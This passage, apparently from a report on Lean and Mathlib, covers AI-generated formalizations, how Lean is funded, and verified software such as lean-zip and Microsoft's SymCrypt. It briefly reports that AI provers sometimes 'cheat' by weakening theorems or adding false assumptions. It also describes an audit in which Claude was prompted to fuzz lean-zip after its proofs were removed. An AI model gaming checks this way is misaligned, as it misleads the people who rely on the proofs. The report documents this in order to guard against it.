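Very little of the code can enter Mathlib soon. Anthropic says the code is not in a form that Mathlib would accept. Even without its automatically generated boilerplate, it comes to about 10.5 million lines, which would take about 41 years to add at Mathlib's average rate of growth since 2017. According to The Next Web, Buzzard says that reviewers are reluctant to look at AI-generated code because most of it is poor, and that Mathlib doesn't currently accept AI reviews. By then Mathlib had around 3,000 open pull requests, with over 600 in the active review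 queue, about twice as many as a year earlier if both queue counts use the same definition.

By contrast, the Grothendieck counterexample is 1,076 lines long, and Buzzard's correspondent submitted it to Mathlib at his suggestion. Companies must submit their contributions in pieces small enough for a person to read, even though they can take in the whole library at once.

### Rules and requests

Volunteers can refuse code submitted to their projects. According to the project page Sphere Packing in Lean, every pull request has to pass automatic checks and get a reviewer's approval, and the same rules applied to Gauss's proof. But a company can do as it likes in its own copy of a project, and volunteers can only ask it to meet most of their other expectations.

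*Co-authorship.* The software that records changes to a Lean project lets contributors name co-authors for each change. Chris Henson said in January 2026 that people had already listed Aristotle this way in Mathlib, and that Claude can add itself automatically. The practice is voluntary and records which tool was involved without giving it academic credit. The sphere-packing team's paper lists Poiroux as an author, but not Gauss.

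*Disclosure.* The same month, Tao (2026) asked in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs* how contributors to the prime number theorem project should report their use of AI. One of his reasons was that labels would help with future training, so disclosure also helps AI developers. Kontorovich asked whether code still counted as his own if Claude had only reminded him of the syntax. Others suggested a standard form, and Eric Vergo posted the complete log of a session with Claude. The discussion produced no rule. Mathlib's guide asks for disclosure, and its maintainers can reject a pull request that breaks the guide, but they cannot reliably detect hidden AI use. Palomar can require a disclosure file with every entry, but the file's accuracy still depends on the author's honesty.

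People seem to have no way to register that they intend to formalize a whole theorem, since Palomar and VibeRegistry list finished proofs. Within a project, they can often reserve a task, as they could in sphere packing, and Tau Ceti's agents avoid work that somebody else has claimed. The closest equivalent for whole theorems is a "dedicated-external-project rule" for a set of formalization problems on Lean's website. Under this rule, Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* leaves out the eight-dimensional case because a team was already working on it. The organizers can enforce the rule for their own problems, but a company can find others elsewhere. Math, Inc. chose sphere packing as a test for Gauss when the project was public and had a detailed blueprint. A public registry could make matters worse by giving less considerate companies a list of similar targets.

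AI companies are asked, but not required, to leave student projects alone. Hariharan's team protected his master's thesis by keeping its code private until June 2025, but this also kept out the volunteers who arrived as soon as the project opened.

### Whether companies add to volunteer work or use it up

Buzzard is the most prominent person to argue that the companies make volunteer work more valuable. He told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon." Some of Anthropic's experiments suggest that volunteers could do similar work. Formalizing Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, took three days and only three personal Claude subscriptions. David Renshaw, who helped to check the sphere-packing code, hoped that experts would write commentaries on it, as chess players did on the games of DeepMind's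 AlphaZero. Avigad reported in March that the community was "cautiously optimistic" about working with Math, Inc.

Patrick Massot, a mathematician who has worked on Mathlib for years, predicts that AI companies, "especially MathInc," will turn the field into a "giant radioactive wasteland that will never be able to sustain life again" (quoted in Baez 2026, *AI and formalization*). He advises young people to choose less glamorous projects that companies are less likely to destroy. He thinks the main benefits of formalization are better understanding of mathematics and wider access to it, and that these come from the slow work that follows a first proof. If companies take the credit for the first proof, he argues, fewer people will have a reason to do that work.

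Buzzard and Massot are partly talking about different people. Buzzard is an established professor whose grant pays for more than the headline theorem, so he could lose the race without serious harm, unlike a doctoral student whose thesis was that theorem. Massot therefore seems right about the risk to newcomers, even if Buzzard is right about the benefit to mathematics. Nobody appears to have measured whether fewer newcomers are joining. The sphere-packing team kept holding weekly meetings and recruiting volunteers after Gauss finished, which is some evidence against a wasteland, but its leaders had already spent two years on the project.

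John Baez, the mathematician who passed on Massot's warning, wants famous and powerful mathematicians to keep stressing that understanding matters and to reward the people who pursue it. That would help with the problem Massot describes, because a student could then build a career on good definitions and a readable proof, even if a company had finished the theorem first.

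## Who pays for Lean and Mathlib

For several years, only Leonardo de Moura, then a researcher at Microsoft, and the student Sebastian Ullrich added code to Lean. As more people used Lean, they expected a better product. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that Lean would now be "impossible to run" without philanthropy.

Large companies have employed de Moura throughout. He now works for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Lean FRO's *About* also lists him as the FRO's chief architect, so Amazon presumably contributes some of his time as well as money.

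In the fall of 2021, the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a center focused on Lean, with Jeremy Avigad as director. A week later Convergent Research, which incubates scientific nonprofits, asked de Moura and Ullrich whether they wanted to turn Lean into one. They founded the Lean FRO in 2023. The founding gifts included $5 million from Simons Foundation International. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* also lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Richard Merkin Foundation as supporters, without giving amounts.

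### The main gifts and grants

Some of the money below goes to people who work in Lean, and not to the Lean FRO or the Mathlib Initiative.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Hoskinson | Carnegie Mellon University | $20 million | Fall 2021 | A center focused on Lean |
| Simons Foundation International | Lean FRO | $5 million | 2023 | Founding the FRO |
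| EPSRC (UK) | Kevin Buzzard's project | £1 million | From 2024, over five years | Fermat's Last Theorem |
| XTX Markets, founding donor | AI for Math Fund | $18 million, up from $9.2 million at launch | December 2024 to September 2025 | AI tools for mathematics |
| Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5 million | July 2025 | A natural-language interface |
| Alex Gerko | Mathlib Initiative | $5 million | July 2025 | Supporting and extending Mathlib |
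| National Science Foundation (US) | ICARM | Not stated | Launched September 2025 | An institute for computer-aided mathematics |
| Harmonic | Lean FRO | $300,000 | February 2026 | General support |
| XTX Markets | AI for Math Fund | $13.5 million | March 2026 | A second round and small grants |
| Amazon | Lean FRO | Undisclosed | July 2026 | Long-term support |
| XTX Markets | Lean FRO | Undisclosed | September 2026 | Additional support |
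| OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation | Mathematicians | $15 million in money and resources | October 2026 | Assessing AI-produced research |
| XTX Markets | Buzzard's Langlands Lab | £5 million | October 2026 | AI-assisted research and training |

Alex Gerko founded XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* says the FRO's half of the gift would go toward making Lean easier to use by connecting formal proofs with ordinary mathematical writing. The other half paid to create the Mathlib Initiative, which was meant to broaden the library and add definitions useful for programming.

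Companies that use Lean began giving later. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* describes the gift as the start of a partnership (MSI is the company's term for mathematical superintelligence). Amazon didn't say how much it gave, but its donation was the largest single one in the FRO's history, so it must have exceeded $5 million.

In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Amazon's Byron Cook and Shawn Bice explain why the company wants Lean to develop outside Amazon. They argue that customers, auditors and regulators trust a proof more easily when they can inspect the tools behind it, and that Amazon benefits from the libraries and tools other people write. These reasons come from a donor, but the first is strong because a company's proofs about its own products would be less convincing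 if it also controlled the checker. In *Grants*, Grundy (2025) invited proposals for Amazon research awards that could support work on CSLib, a computer science library in Lean.

The FRO's timeline includes the gifts from Harmonic and Amazon, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic have joined the Simons Foundation (2026) in a program to help mathematicians deal with AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), OpenAI will contribute $5 million of the $15 million, but the partners haven't said how the other two will split the rest. The Simons Foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other work on assessing AI results, and the companies will give recipients AI tools and computing resources. Some of this could reach Lean's users, but neither the Lean FRO nor the Mathlib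 Initiative is a named recipient.

The main public investment in the United States is the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) at Carnegie Mellon, which the National Science Foundation funds and Avigad directs. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes it as a resource center whose "innovation engineers" help mathematicians use the technology. At its first workshop, in October 2025, specialists in partial differential equations spent a week with people who knew how to write mathematics in Lean. Buzzard, a number theorist who took part remotely, said he could help write code about these equations that neither he nor a specialist could write alone. DARPA, the US defense research agency, has also selected 13 teams, including one at NYU, for a program to build an AI collaborator for mathematicians rather than to maintain Lean.

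### How the AI for Math Fund works

Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs time-limited science funds, launched the AI for Math Fund with XTX Markets in December 2024. It supports projects that are unlikely to happen under normal commercial or academic conditions. Researchers, nonprofits and companies could apply in four categories:

- *Software tools* reliable enough for everyday use, such as programs for autoformalization or proof generation.
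- *Datasets*, meaning open collections of theorems, proofs and problems.
- *Field building*, which covers textbooks, courses and other resources.
- *Breakthrough ideas*, for approaches with a high risk of failure and a large potential reward.

Terence Tao advises the fund. It limited each grant to $1 million over up to 24 months. In September 2025 it awarded $18 million to 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each. The total was about twice the amount announced at launch.

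In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy announced another $13.5 million, which brought the total to $31.5 million. The new money consisted of $10.5 million for the second main round and $3 million for micro-grants and building up the field.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* describes a second round of grants, ranging from $100,000 to $1 million and lasting 12 to 24 months. Applicants submitted an abstract by March 30, and the fund invited some of them to write a full proposal. Recipients must make all their code, data and research openly available. At the first round's average grant, $10.5 million would support about 17 projects. Decisions were due in August, but the fund does not appear to have published the winners.

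The fund also offers seed grants of up to $100,000 and accepts applications for them at any time. It planned to place students with the first round's winners for ten weeks in the summer of 2026, on stipends of $20,000 to $30,000.

The LMFDB is an online encyclopedia of number theory with over a billion concrete statements, thousands of times as many as Mathlib has theorems. David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT are connecting it to Mathlib with Chris Birkbeck, who also worked on the sphere-packing project. The team plans to formally define what the database's numbers mean, then make its results available in Mathlib as statements that nobody has yet proved in Lean. Formalizing all of them in advance would be impractical, but a person or an AI agent could search them while looking for a proof and formalize only the few that the finished proof needs.

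MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* gives an example from Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One step depends on a particular curve having only finitely many rational points, none of a certain troublesome kind. Computer algebra systems can easily verify this, but Sutherland says that nobody could realistically prove it with pencil and paper and that it may not be easy to formalize either. With the planned connection, a mathematician could find the fact first and prove it formally later. Any theorem that relied on the fact would remain unfinished until someone supplied that proof.

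Buzzard leads a project to formalize the statements of hundreds of recent theorems from leading journals. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* states that the aim is to give AI systems clear targets at the frontier of research. Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* describes it as a two-year project. The money pays for expert work on statements, which a kernel can't check. The project should also extend the formal libraries, because many recent theorems involve objects that nobody has yet defined in Lean.

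The fund supports work on Isabelle as well as Lean. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* announces a collaboration with the University of Copenhagen and King's College London. Andrei Popescu, who leads the project, wants proof assistants to learn highly structured information from earlier definitions and proofs. The project aims to combine this approach with language models, which are more flexible but less transparent and less reliable.

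At EPFL in Switzerland, Maryna Viazovska and her colleagues are developing an open framework based on Lean blueprints. EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* quotes her goal of teaching machines to "understand and communicate" fluently in the language of mathematics. The field is small, and the same people often appear in different projects. For example, the project's EPFL site lists activities in fall 2025 by Auguste Poiroux, who later spoke for Math, Inc. when it finished formalizing Viazovska's theorem.

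It is too early to judge the fund by its results, because a two-year grant from September 2025 runs until late 2027. The EPFL team has given talks and taught a course in which students autoformalize mathematics. One talk, on testing AI provers with research-level problems, took place in the month of the awards, so most of the work it presented must have come before the grant.

### What the Mathlib Initiative pays for

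The Mathlib Initiative's first priority is reviewing pull requests. In its plan for October 2025 to September 2026, it promised a paid editorial team of research mathematicians with experience of Mathlib. They would assess each new pull request, give it a first review where they could, and send it to a suitable expert. The plan also covers documentation, tools for extracting AI training data from Mathlib, automatic closing of abandoned pull requests, and monitoring of the libraries that build on Mathlib.

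Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mathlib Initiative, Metaprogrammer* advertises one of the jobs, a full-time, fully remote position paying $100,000 to $160,000 plus benefits. The main task is to write new tactics, linters and editor tools. Secondary duties are maintaining the existing ones and reviewing other people's metaprograms. The employee submits pull requests like any other contributor, and colleagues, volunteers or maintainers review them.

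The Initiative has influence over Mathlib but no authority over it. The Lean Community's list of maintainers includes the Initiative's director, Johan Commelin, and two of its senior managers, Adam Topaz and Oliver Nash. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few other people have the necessary experience.

Volunteers can also request work from the paid staff. In the thread Massot opened, Nash announced a public task list in November 2025 and said the Initiative would consider every request but would close those too far outside its remit. Massot welcomed having an outside organization handle payroll and legal matters because, he said, nobody in the community was competent to do this "or even willing to learn."

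Paying people to do all of Mathlib's reviewing would cost about $260,000 to $830,000 a year, which is not especially expensive. This assumes the two to four full-time jobs estimated earlier, at the advertised salaries plus 30% for benefits and overhead. But money can't create experienced reviewers. The review queue roughly doubled in the year to September 2026 even with paid staff, though AI may have increased the number of submissions.

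### The Lean FRO's deadline

The Lean FRO is temporary by design. In December 2025 de Moura said that it had 19 members and must be self-sustaining in August 2028, when it is to become the Lean Foundation. The Simons Foundation compares the planned foundation with those that support Linux and the programming language Rust, both of which depend heavily on contributions from companies that use the software.

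De Moura's slides give the deadline but no source of income. In its plan for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO says that "customers" want tools for AI agents to come with Lean, and promises to turn one such tool, lean-beam, into a "product." But it intends to distribute lean-beam with Lean, which is free, and De Moura says that the FRO operates like a start-up, so "customers" may simply mean users rather than people who pay.

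The FRO's size gives a rough idea of how much the foundation will need. Suppose its 19 people cost as much as the Mathlib Initiative's metaprogrammer, with the same allowance for benefits and overhead:

```
19 × $100,000 × 1.3  ≈  $2.5 million a year
19 × $160,000 × 1.3  ≈  $4.0 million a year
```

At that rate, the $10.3 million in gifts with published amounts would last between two and a half and just over four years. The FRO was smaller at first and has received other gifts, so this doesn't mean it is about to run out of money. To cover the same costs from company contributions, the foundation would need 8 to 13 companies to each give as much as Harmonic did, every year. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would have to be worth roughly $60 million to $100 million.

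Pramaana Labs, a company that works on Lean-based verification, launched in June 2026 with $27 million from Khosla Ventures, about 1.8 times the combined $15.3 million in gifts of known size to the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative.

The Mathlib Initiative has no such deadline. Nash said it can remain a program of Renaissance Philanthropy indefinitely or become an independent nonprofit. But if it employed ten people at the advertised salaries, Gerko's $5 million would last about two and a half to four years. It could then need a new donor at about the time the FRO has to find a permanent income.

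### Dependence on a few donors

Gerko gave $10 million of the $15.3 million, or 65%. Amazon's gift of more than $5 million reduces his share to less than half, though an undisclosed gift in September from his firm, XTX, would raise their combined share again. The Mathlib Initiative depends more on Gerko than the FRO does. In February 2026, the Initiative's home page listed him as the only donor.

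His firm is also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund and pays for Buzzard's new lab. These projects have separate budgets, but a bad year for XTX could affect all of them. XTX also has a financial interest in AI. A headline on XTX Markets' *News* mentions the firm "striking gold with Anthropic," so it has apparently profited from an AI company whose models write a great deal of Lean.

But Gerko and XTX can easily afford to continue. XTX has committed over £350 million to charity since 2020. Its support for mathematics goes well beyond Lean, with recent commitments including £26 million for pure mathematics at British universities.

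Donors have more influence over what people build than over which proofs Lean accepts. Anyone can inspect the official kernel or recheck a proof with an independent one, so Amazon couldn't easily buy a favorable result. It could encourage the FRO to spend more time on software verification, which is prominent in the current plan. But software verification was one of the FRO's aims from the start, so its prominence isn't evidence of pressure from Amazon.

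Losing a major donor would therefore mostly threaten the continued upkeep of Lean and Mathlib. People could still use Lean and check existing proofs, but with fewer paid staff, more of the work would fall to volunteers.

### New tools and upkeep

Most of the money given for a specific purpose is for new tools. The AI for Math Fund's $31.5 million and Gerko's $5 million for the FRO's new interface total $36.5 million, about seven times the Mathlib Initiative's $5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy's list of the fund's first 29 projects includes only one whose title is clearly about maintaining Mathlib, "Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib." The titles may not show all such work, and at least two winners, Buzzard and Damiano Testa, are Mathlib maintainers. The fund's purpose is also to develop AI for mathematics, so most of its money would not be expected to go to maintenance.

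The comparison leaves out the Lean FRO's general funding, which pays for both. The FRO's plan for its third year, from August 2025, included helping Mathlib's maintainers reduce technical debt. The latest plan doesn't repeat that goal, but it includes faster type-class searches, which would speed up all of Mathlib, and tests that show when a change to Lean breaks other people's projects. The plan also includes a Python connection, a web-based workbench and three AI projects called Tau Ceti, Palomar (a proof registry) and Hex (a set of algebra programs that AI agents write and verify). The FRO doesn't publish how much it spends on each, so its budget can't settle the comparison.

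The two kinds of work are also hard to separate. A linter is a new tool, but it saves reviewers time for years. The metaprogrammer mostly writes such tools, which may be a better use of a salary than fixing old code by hand.

In their essay against rushed formalization, Avigad and colleagues also warn that if people spend millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses, the failure could discourage good research and make it hard to try again. Five of the seven signatories have senior roles at ICARM, the Lean FRO or the Mathlib Initiative, so they have an interest in where the money goes, although they wrote as individuals. The seven don't object to AI or to large projects. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because other mathematicians built on both.

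The newest large grant fits their advice better than a simple split between tools and upkeep would suggest. According to Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026), Buzzard's Langlands Lab will produce new results verified in Lean, along with papers and free interactive tools that help other mathematicians understand them. This work could give Mathlib useful definitions, but somebody would still have to review and maintain them. The lab alone will receive more than Gerko's founding gift to the Mathlib Initiative.

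## Lean for verifying software

Even after Lean's kernel accepts a theorem about a program, the theorem is useful only if the program that actually runs behaves like the one in the theorem. The two main ways to connect them are to write the program in Lean and prove things about it there, or to translate existing code, usually Rust, into Lean and prove things about the translation.

### Programs written in Lean

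*We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes writing a decoder for the Zstandard compression format in Lean. At one point the decoder reads the first byte of a block of data. If the block were empty, a C program could read whatever happened to be in memory, and a program in most newer languages would stop with an error. The Lean code includes a short proof that this kind of block always contains exactly one byte, so it can't be empty.

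The engineer also asked several language models to prove a harder theorem about the table that the decoder uses to turn bits back into symbols. The models proved it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to change some of the code that builds the table. The decoder runs ten times slower than the standard program.

A slow program that is obviously correct can also serve as the specification for a better one. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides, shows a three-line program that de Moura wrote to apply a function to every element of a tree. He then asked an AI for a version that handles very deep trees better. It returned 70 lines, including a proof that both versions give the same result for every tree.

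The kernel checks only the proof. Lean's compiler translates the program into C, a C compiler translates that into machine code, and Lean's runtime manages memory while the program runs. Users have to trust all of these as well as the specification. Some projects avoid having to trust some of these components. For example, a developer at zkSecurity has AI agents write processor instructions directly and prove them correct in Lean. No compiler has to be trusted, but the proof depends on a formal model of the processor.

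### lean-zip

The best-known program that AI has both written and proved in Lean is lean-zip, a version of the widely used C compression library zlib. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO set Claude to work on it with little guidance and no special tools. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. De Moura announced the result on February 28 in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), while Claude was still working on a faster version. CC's *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the whole effort at about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 merged pull requests between February 19 and April 22.

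With shorter names, the main theorem is:

```
theorem decompress_compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem means that if you compress any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) at any compression level, then decompress the result, you get the original back without an error.

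The size limit exists because Claude gave the decompressor a fixed budget of steps, a common way to show Lean that a function eventually stops. The limit ensures that the budget is large enough and is unrelated to compression itself. De Moura thought a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. In later slides from the Lean FRO, the caller chooses the maximum output size instead, which also protects against small malicious files that expand until they fill the computer's memory.

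On its own, the theorem is much weaker than a proof that the library is correct. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, but a decompressor often receives files from other programs, including malicious ones. De Moura's evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib is that it passes zlib's tests.

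### The audit of lean-zip

In April a blogger had Claude attack the library, and published the results as *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up when it learned the code was verified. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it misbehaves. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside it.

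The first flaw was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems proved about it. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and the code requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's size. This denial-of-service flaw let a 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes crash the program.

The second was a memory error in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, and a malicious archive can make n the largest number that fits in 64 bits:

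```
n        =  2^64 − 1
24 + n   =  2^64 + 23,  which a 64-bit computer stores as 23
```

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, overwriting the memory that followed. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and the Lean developers had a fix pending when the post appeared.

Both bugs could be triggered in lean-zip because its archive reader did not reject impossible sizes. A theorem about the archive reader could have exposed the missing check, but only a change to the Lean runtime could protect other Lean programs.

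The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the theorems may not be the main reason for it. Lean's ordinary safety checks already prevent many memory errors, and the audit didn't include a Lean program without theorems for comparison. Fuzzers that look for crashes also reveal little about whether the output is correct, which is what the main theorem is about. Still, there is a real contrast with zlib, which is written in C. Its change log, on *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists a recently fixed error that could let the program write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

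### Rust code translated into Lean

Companies with large, fast libraries can't easily rewrite them in Lean. Microsoft instead translates parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, from Rust into Lean. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM constantly computes remainders after division by Q = 3,329, and the function below finds them without dividing. R is 2^32 divided by Q, rounded up to 1,290,168.

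```
Rust                            Lean, after translation

fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {        def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let q = (*x * R) >> 32;         let y ← x * R
  *x = *x - q * Q;                let q ← y >>> 32
}                                 let z ← q * Q
                                  x - z
```

If x is 5,000, then x × R divided by 2^32 is about 1.5. The shift `>> 32` drops the fraction and leaves 1. Subtracting 1 × 3,329 from 5,000 gives 1,671, the correct remainder.

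The program Charon extracts the Rust compiler's internal version of the code, and Aeneas then turns it into the Lean function. The Rust function changes `x` in place, while the Lean function returns a new number. Aeneas can translate it this way because Rust's ownership rules stop two parts of a program from changing the same memory at once. The proof therefore doesn't have to track pointers, which is what makes C so laborious to verify. `Result` records that any step might fail, for example because a number becomes too large.

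The theorem about this function is short:

```
theorem reduce_spec (x : U64) (h : x.val < 2 * Q.val) :
    reduce x {| r => r.val = x.val % Q.val |}
```

The theorem states that for every x below 6,658, the function finishes without an error and returns the remainder. Aeneas's tactics go through the code and reduce the proof to three facts about whole numbers, which another tactic proves automatically.

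This route doesn't rely on Lean's compiler to produce the program that runs, but users have to trust several other things:

- *The translation.* According to *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026), Ho and colleagues have shown that the method behind Aeneas is sound for an idealized version of Rust. The programs that carry out the translation could still contain bugs.
- *Models written by hand.* Aeneas can't translate some library functions and special processor instructions, so people describe their behavior themselves. The SymCrypt project has 133 such models of low-level operations, 11 of which are axioms. The team tests the others against real hardware.
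- *The Rust compiler and the computer.*
- *Lean's compiler*, because some of the proofs use native evaluation.

Aeneas doesn't support concurrency, and it has only limited support for unsafe Rust, in which programmers take over some safety checks from the compiler. According to the Lean FRO's slides, unsafe code accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, so the method provides less coverage for the code that causes most of them. A Google team is building a tool called Anneal to address this.

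### What Microsoft has proved

Ho and colleagues have verified 16,680 lines of Rust with about 237,000 lines of Lean. Reviewers have to read only a small part of the Lean, namely the 2,827 lines containing the formal versions of the standards and the axioms for processor instructions, plus the statements of the main theorems. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in preview versions of Windows. Several other algorithms in the project are experimental and not part of SymCrypt.

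The proofs exposed a few bugs. One was in a function that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers for FrodoKEM, another key-exchange algorithm. It should return 255 if the lists are equal and 0 if they aren't. The function combines the differences into one number d, which is 0 only when the lists match. It then subtracts 1, shifts the result right by 8 bits and keeps the last 8 bits.

| d | d − 1, in 32 bits | Function returns | Correct answer |
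|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,294,967,295 | 255 | 255 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | 511 | 1 | 0 |
| 65,281 | 65,280 | 255 | 0 |

In the last row, two different lists pass as equal. Shifting by 16 places instead of 8 gives the right answer every time, and with that correction Aeneas's tactics proved the theorem automatically. The mistake was serious because it could make the program return a value that depends on a secret when it should have rejected the message.

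The proofs also exposed a bug in SHA-3 that could overwrite part of the output, but SymCrypt's developers found it independently by testing.

The theorems don't cover side channels, such as differences in running time that reveal part of a key. De Moura's essay uses a timing leak as its example of a flaw that proof would catch and testing would miss. A proof could in principle catch one, but SymCrypt currently relies on testing and analysis of the compiled program to find such leaks.

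### Cedar, SampCert, Move and Signal

Cedar is Amazon's language for authorization policies, the rules about who may do what in an application. Its validator checks each policy in advance and is sound if, roughly, the policies it accepts won't later fail with certain kinds of error. According to de Moura, proving the validator sound took 18 person-days. Cedar's production code is in Rust, and Amazon tests it against a Lean model instead of translating it, so the proof applies directly only to the model.

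SampCert generates random noise for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without revealing whether any particular person is in the data. The noise has to follow an exact probability distribution, because small errors can reveal who is in the data. According to the Lean FRO, more than 12,000 lines of proof show that SampCert's noise follows the right distributions. AWS Clean Rooms, an Amazon service for analyzing shared data, uses SampCert. A purpose-built program extracts the code that runs, so users have to trust that program instead of Lean's compiler.

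Move is a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the checker in 27 working days, with 39,000 lines of Lean. He estimated that the work would have taken five to six months without AI, or about four to five times as long, but nobody has repeated it without AI to check. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas, including how to reason about one function calling another. The Lean FRO classes the result as metatheory, meaning it concerns the rules of the language rather than any particular contract.

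Signal Shot is more ambitious and much less complete. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes it as a challenge to the community to verify the protocol and app of the messaging service Signal. The Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation announced it in Paris in April 2026, and Signal is a partner. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), the foundation's slides from that week, the work has three stages:

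1. One group proves that the protocol is secure in an abstract model of an attacker. Another translates Signal's Rust functions with Aeneas and proves that each does its job.
2. The project connects the two, by proving that the functions really carry out the protocol.
3. It then verifies how the app manages sessions and how the different protocols work together.

The project began with a complete proof for at least one arithmetic function, and the slides called for volunteers to help fill in specifications and proofs for the rest. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports that the company had already helped Signal verify some of its newest code with F*, another proof-oriented language.

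The later stages test a claim in de Moura's essay that components with proofs can be combined without the usual integration bugs. This is true if the components' specifications match. A theorem that a function multiplies correctly can be combined with a theorem that an attacker can't read a message only after somebody proves the steps between them, and Signal Shot has a whole stage for that work.

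### How well AI writes proofs and specifications

Ho and colleagues tested three models on seven hard proofs from SymCrypt, each of which they expected to take a person hours and hundreds of lines. Only Claude Opus 5 completed all seven, each in a single session. It was about 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.8. The team chose the proofs from its own project and had already tuned its tools for AI, so models might do worse elsewhere.

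The same team initially took about six months to verify ML-KEM's central routine. By September 2026, an agent could formalize, write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The researchers put the average cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. At $3 a line, all 16,680 lines would cost about $50,000.

In the seven-proof test, the models received finished specifications, so the test doesn't measure whether they can write good ones. Agents helped draft SymCrypt's specifications, but each algorithm had a detailed public standard that the Lean version could follow almost line by line, and official test values that the team could run it against. People then reviewed the result. Most software has no comparable standard or test values to check a specification against.

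The team also found that models still sometimes "cheat" by weakening a theorem or adding a false assumption. Agents working on proofs therefore may not edit the specifications, axioms or Rust code without human approval. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applies Aristotle and another AI prover, Aleph, to Rust code for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. There too, the kernel rejects invalid proofs but does not detect weak specifications.

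### What carries over from mathematics

Lean's kernel checks proofs about programs the same way it checks proofs about numbers, so software projects benefit from every improvement to it. General automation such as `grind` also carries over to software verification. Much of the models' skill carries over as well, since Claude worked on lean-zip without special training for it.

Mathlib helps when a program involves real mathematics. SampCert's proofs use the Poisson summation formula from Fourier analysis, which was already in the library. SymCrypt's proofs use Mathlib's finite fields and polynomials. They also needed an argument that one of ML-KEM's loops always stops. The loop fills an array with pseudorandom numbers below 3,329 and discards any that are too large, so in principle it could run forever. But the function that generates the numbers, Keccak, only permutes a finite set of states.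 If the loop runs long enough, Keccak must return to its starting state, which contains enough zeros to supply acceptable numbers. Two cryptographers had published this argument, and an agent turned it into a 1,400-line proof in less than an hour.

Verifying most programs takes little advanced mathematics, but it does require formal descriptions of programming languages, memory, processors and concurrency, which people have had to build separately. Aeneas's support for Rust alone takes 29,000 lines of Lean. CSLib, the computer science library, is meant to provide a shared foundation, as Mathlib does for mathematics. Its steering committee includes people from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Stanford and the Lean FRO. For distributed systems, in which many computers have to agree, Sergey's group has built a verifier called Veil. While using it on a protocol named Rabia, the group found an inconsistency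 in an earlier formal verification, which two other tools had missed.

Long programs also caused problems that mathematicians rarely meet. Verification tools turn a program into a list of facts to prove, and in Lean the time this took used to grow faster than the program's length. The Lean FRO has written a new framework, SymM, whose running time grew only in proportion to length on a test of up to 1,000 repeated steps. The FRO plans to improve SymM further in the period to February 2027, but Aeneas doesn't use it yet. An engineer writing on ImperialViolet ran into similar limits when trying to prove that fast processor code matched a Lean function. The proofs worked for tiny functions, but neither the engineer nor several language models could get them to work for larger ones.

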